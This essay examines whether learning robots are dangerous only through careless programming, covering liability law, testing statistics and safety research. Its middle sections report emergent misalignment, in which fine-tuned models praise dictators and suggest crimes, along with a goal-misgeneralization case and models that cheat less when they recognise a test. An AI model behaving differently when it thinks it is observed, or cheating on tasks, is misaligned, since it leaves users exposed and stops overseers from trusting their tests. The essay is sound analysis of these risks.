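Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, who programmed robots to refuse unsafe orders, argued in Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (2017) that the main problem is the people who make and use robots. In one example, a care robot takes an elderly woman to the park, where she falls asleep on a bench. A passing prankster orders it to fetch a pizza, and it leaves her alone. In another, a disgruntled employee tricks a factory robot into causing havoc and makes it look like a malfunction.

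Briggs and Scheutz's own robot checked each order against a list of questions, such as whether it could obey and whether obeying would break a norm. When told to walk off the edge of a table, it refused because there was nothing ahead to support it. When the person promised to catch it, it obeyed. The person did catch it, but Briggs and Scheutz admit that someone malicious could have let it fall.

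A careful programmer would stop a care robot from taking orders from strangers, but protecting people from the robot's owner is much harder. An owner who tells the robot to lock the front door may want to keep burglars out or keep a frightened partner in, and the robot may not be able to tell which. Better programming can make such abuse less common, but a well-made robot can still be dangerous if its owner means harm.

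Commercial pressure, by contrast, mostly does harm by making people careless. Russell expected market forces to help, since a single robot that cooks a cat "will be the end of the domestic robot industry". But if the whole industry shares the harm from one company's mistake, each company has too little reason to avoid making one.

Suppose ten companies each expect to earn €100 million from household robots. One of them could earn an extra €30 million by skipping six months of tests, but this would create a 10% risk of a scandal that ruins all ten. Its own expected loss is 0.1 × €100 million = €10 million, which is less than the extra €30 million, but the expected loss to the industry is 0.1 × €1,000 million = €100 million.

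Companies also have reasons to reduce human supervision. Vallor and Bekey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots*, note that supervisors are expensive and much slower than computers. In late 2017, Uber went from two operators in each of its self-driving test cars to one. In March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the operator had been distracted by a phone and that Uber had supervised its operators poorly. A second person in the car might have been watching the road, though the NTSB did not blame the crash on cost-cutting.

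This supports the claim that carelessness is to blame, though the careless people may not be the programmers. Managers usually decide how many operators to pay for and when to release a product.

### When careful people disagree

Self-driving cars improve partly by making mistakes on real roads. Vallor and Bekey point out that Tesla's customers accept this risk in exchange for the latest technology, but pedestrians have not agreed to it. The cars might save many lives later. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total effect on welfare, may therefore accept some deaths now. A follower of Kant may answer that nobody is entitled to use pedestrians in this way.

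Suppose two companies have the same test results and equally diligent engineers. One releases its self-driving car now and the other waits five years. Critics of the first will point to the people its cars hit, and critics of the second to the people human drivers killed in the meantime. More testing could improve both companies' estimates of how many people would die either way, but it couldn't settle how to weigh those deaths against each other.

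The same is true of many smaller choices, such as whether a car should stop fully at a stop sign when the driver behind expects it to roll through. Elkus's premise is that values are hard to teach because they differ between societies. The Future of Life Institute called this reasonable, even though it accused him of taking Russell's remarks out of context. Some people will think the robot does wrong whatever the programmers choose, so their disapproval doesn't show that anyone was careless.

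### A side effect that surprised the experts

The best evidence against the claim comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

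Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. So the change depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues soon found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, money and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After GPT-4o was trained on the bad car advice, it suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect also appeared when the researchers showed a model no bad examples and only rewarded it for wrong answers.

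In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice. They asked each model eight questions, 30 times each, and another model scored the 240 answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent. Depending on the model, between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. After training on good advice, no model gave more than one misaligned answer in 240.

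The rates vary a lot between studies. They are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models, questions and judges.

| Experiment | Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues, 8 selected questions | Insecure code | 20% |
| Betley and colleagues, 48 questions | Insecure code | 6% |
| Vetter and colleagues, four models | Harmful medical, legal or security advice | 17% to 35% |
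| Nadaf, one model | Insecure code | 1.8% to 5.2% |
| Nadaf, one model | The same code, presented as educational | 4.5% to 8.0% |

In Nadaf's experiment, the educational version did no better than the original, so the effect of apparent purpose may depend on the model or the amount of training.

The leading explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that narrow training on bad answers strengthens the unpleasant ones. Wang and colleagues separated GPT-4o's internal activity into features and found one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Vetter and colleagues got one model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by strengthening a single feature. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated such features,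 they found stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf found a related pattern in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. However, it also stopped the model from learning the intended narrow behaviour, and Nadaf tested only one model.

Some findings are less robust. Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 harmless examples were enough to cure a model trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also reported an apparent cure, after only 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the good and bad answers about the same length, the apparent cure largely disappeared. They also reproduced the original effect, so their results cast more doubt on the cures and on some of the explanations than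 on the danger.

These experiments concern chatbots and have limited relevance to robots that learn from people. When Vetter and colleagues trained models on the human-written documents they had found, the models did not reliably become misaligned. But training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did make them misaligned. This is mildly reassuring about training robots on records of what people did and said. However, robot makers also use model-generated data, as the RobotValues researchers did, and many robots now start from pretrained language models that may contain the same unpleasant characters.

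Insecure code and harmful advice are bad data, but even careful reviewers can miss subtle errors, and Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. More importantly, a careful engineer in 2024 who found a few thousand flawed programs in the data would have expected the model only to write flawed programs. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a survey of experts before publication showed that the wider misalignment was highly unexpected.

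The same engineer would have less excuse in late 2026, because companies can now test for the effect and mix ordinary conversations into the training data. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary chat, and only one of six models became noticeably misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. But robots already in people's homes may have been trained without these precautions.

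### A goal that generalised wrongly

A machine can also learn the wrong goal from data that contain no errors. Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described such a case in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). An agent in a simulated landscape earned points for visiting coloured spheres in an order it had to discover. During training, an expert in the same landscape visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the expert.

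The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, and kept following it while losing points, even though its observations included the points. It had learned to follow its partner, because doing so had always earned as many points as finding the right order.

The researchers gave points for exactly what they wanted, and the expert made no mistakes. A household robot could learn something similar by following the mother as she tidies up, and then help a burglar carry the silver to the door. Testers could discover this by having an actor play a burglar, but only if they thought of it, and no list of tests covers every situation in which two goals lead to different actions.

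### How much testing is enough?

Suppose a robot cooks 3,000 test dinners without harming anything. Its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, because a robot with that rate would pass all 3,000 tests about 5% of the time. In general, after n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To be 95% confident that its robot cooks a pet less than once in a million dinners, a company would need about three million test dinners without a failure. If it sold 100,000 robots that each cooked once a day, a rate of one in a million would still mean a cooked pet every ten days on average.

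This calculation assumes that the robot behaves in tests as it does at home. Recent language models give some reason to doubt this. Anthropic had an investigator examine the internal signals of Claude Mythos 5.2, its November 2026 model, during automated behavioural audits, and a judge scored the findings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts, the signals suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

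The 43% measures only how often this happened. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. A model might behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it assumes nobody will get hurt.

A small experiment suggests that the difference can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told at the start of the instructions that the task was part of a benchmark that measured behaviour. Telling the older Fable 5.1 the same thing lowered its cheating only from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

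The result is tentative, since it comes from a few days' work and one artificial task. But if it held more widely, testers using obvious tests would measure a cheating rate of 7%, while people using the model for similar work would encounter a rate nearly five times as high. Running the same tests a thousand more times would make the 7% more precise, but it would still understate the rate in real use.

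A test kitchen with a stuffed toy in the roasting tin could be just as easy to recognise as a test. Companies could replay recordings from real homes, or monitor robots after they go on sale. Monitoring should reveal how the robots really behave, but the first people to discover a dangerous fault would be customers and their neighbours, who, like Vallor and Bekey's pedestrians, may not have agreed to take part.

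Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Calling this careless by the standards of 2026 would be strange, but nobody can say how much testing would be enough for a model that recognises tests.

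### Two meanings of carelessness

Whether the original claim is true depends largely on what carelessness means. It could mean falling below the good practice of the time, which fits McOwan's complaint about people who test too little and leave out safeguards. In this sense, the claim is false. Researchers who fine-tuned a model on flawed code in 2024 were not careless for failing to predict that it would praise dictators. A company can also follow every accepted standard and still sell a robot to someone who uses it to frighten people.

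Carelessness could also mean releasing anything that its makers don't fully understand. The claim that such robots are dangerous only through careless programming is then nearly true by definition, because almost any unexpected failure shows that the makers didn't fully understand their robot. The only exceptions are deliberate misuse and disagreements about values, which could arise even with a perfectly understood machine.

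But in this sense, everyone who releases a learning robot is careless. Vallor and Bekey call strange outputs from trained networks rare but "virtually ineradicable". Their example is IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but answered "Toronto" in the category of US cities.

The claim that such robots are dangerous only through careless programming sounds reassuring because people assume a good company can simply decide to be careful. But the arguments that best defend it against counterexamples use "careless" in a broader sense, in which no company that sells learning robots is careful enough. McOwan's own, weaker claim avoids this problem.

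### Who pays and who is to blame

Courts don't have to settle on one meaning, because different parts of the law ask different questions. Negligence is close to the first meaning. A maker is negligent if it failed to take reasonable care and somebody suffered harm as a result. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

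Suppose a second camera in the oven would cost €20 per robot. Without it, one robot in 100,000 will burn a child, and a court puts the loss at €5 million. P × L is then €50, which is more than the camera costs, so leaving it out is negligent. Now suppose the camera would protect only cats. If the probability of harm is one in 10,000 and the court values a cat at €1,000, P × L is 10 cents, and the maker may leave the camera out, however much the families love their cats. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, but it shows that even a judgment about carelessness depends on the value someone assigns to a cat.

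Under strict liability, the maker may have to pay for harm even if it took all reasonable care. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive largely follows this rule. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold.

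A defect in a neural network can be very hard to prove. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that there was a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, once the injured person has shown that this is likely.

The directive still lets a maker escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. A company might have used it for emergent misalignment in 2024, but could hardly do so now. Even if its own engineers hadn't read the research, the defence would fail, because the test is the state of scientific knowledge at the time. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a breach of privacy or discrimination alone. A family whose robot showed disgust at a guest's religion would have to rely on other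 laws.

Compensation doesn't settle who deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control. Neither the maker nor the owner of a machine that keeps learning can foresee everything it will do, so there may be nobody we can fairly blame for some harms.

Vallor and Bekey reject this conclusion, at least in a broad sense. They argue that people are always morally accountable for what such machines do, because people deliberately design them. Daniel Tigard replied in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because our ordinary ways of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cover these cases.

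The replies are right that somebody chose to release the machine. If the maker knew it would sometimes behave unpredictably, we can ask the maker to justify taking that risk, much as we would ask someone who kept a tiger. But a company that took the same risk and happened to cause no harm would deserve just as much blame for taking it, so this isn't quite the blame that Matthias thought was missing.

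The choice is also often spread among many people. One company trains the language model, another builds the robot, contractors grade the recordings and the owner teaches the robot the household's habits. Malle hoped that when a robot misbehaved, people could check the full record of its decision and find out what went wrong. This works for a written rule, such as Tesla's old function for rolling through stop signs. It works less well for a neural network, because people can record all of its calculations and still not understand why they produced a particular action. To blame one of these people for the harm itself, we would have to show that they could have foreseen it, and when a training effect surprises even the experts, perhaps none of them could have.
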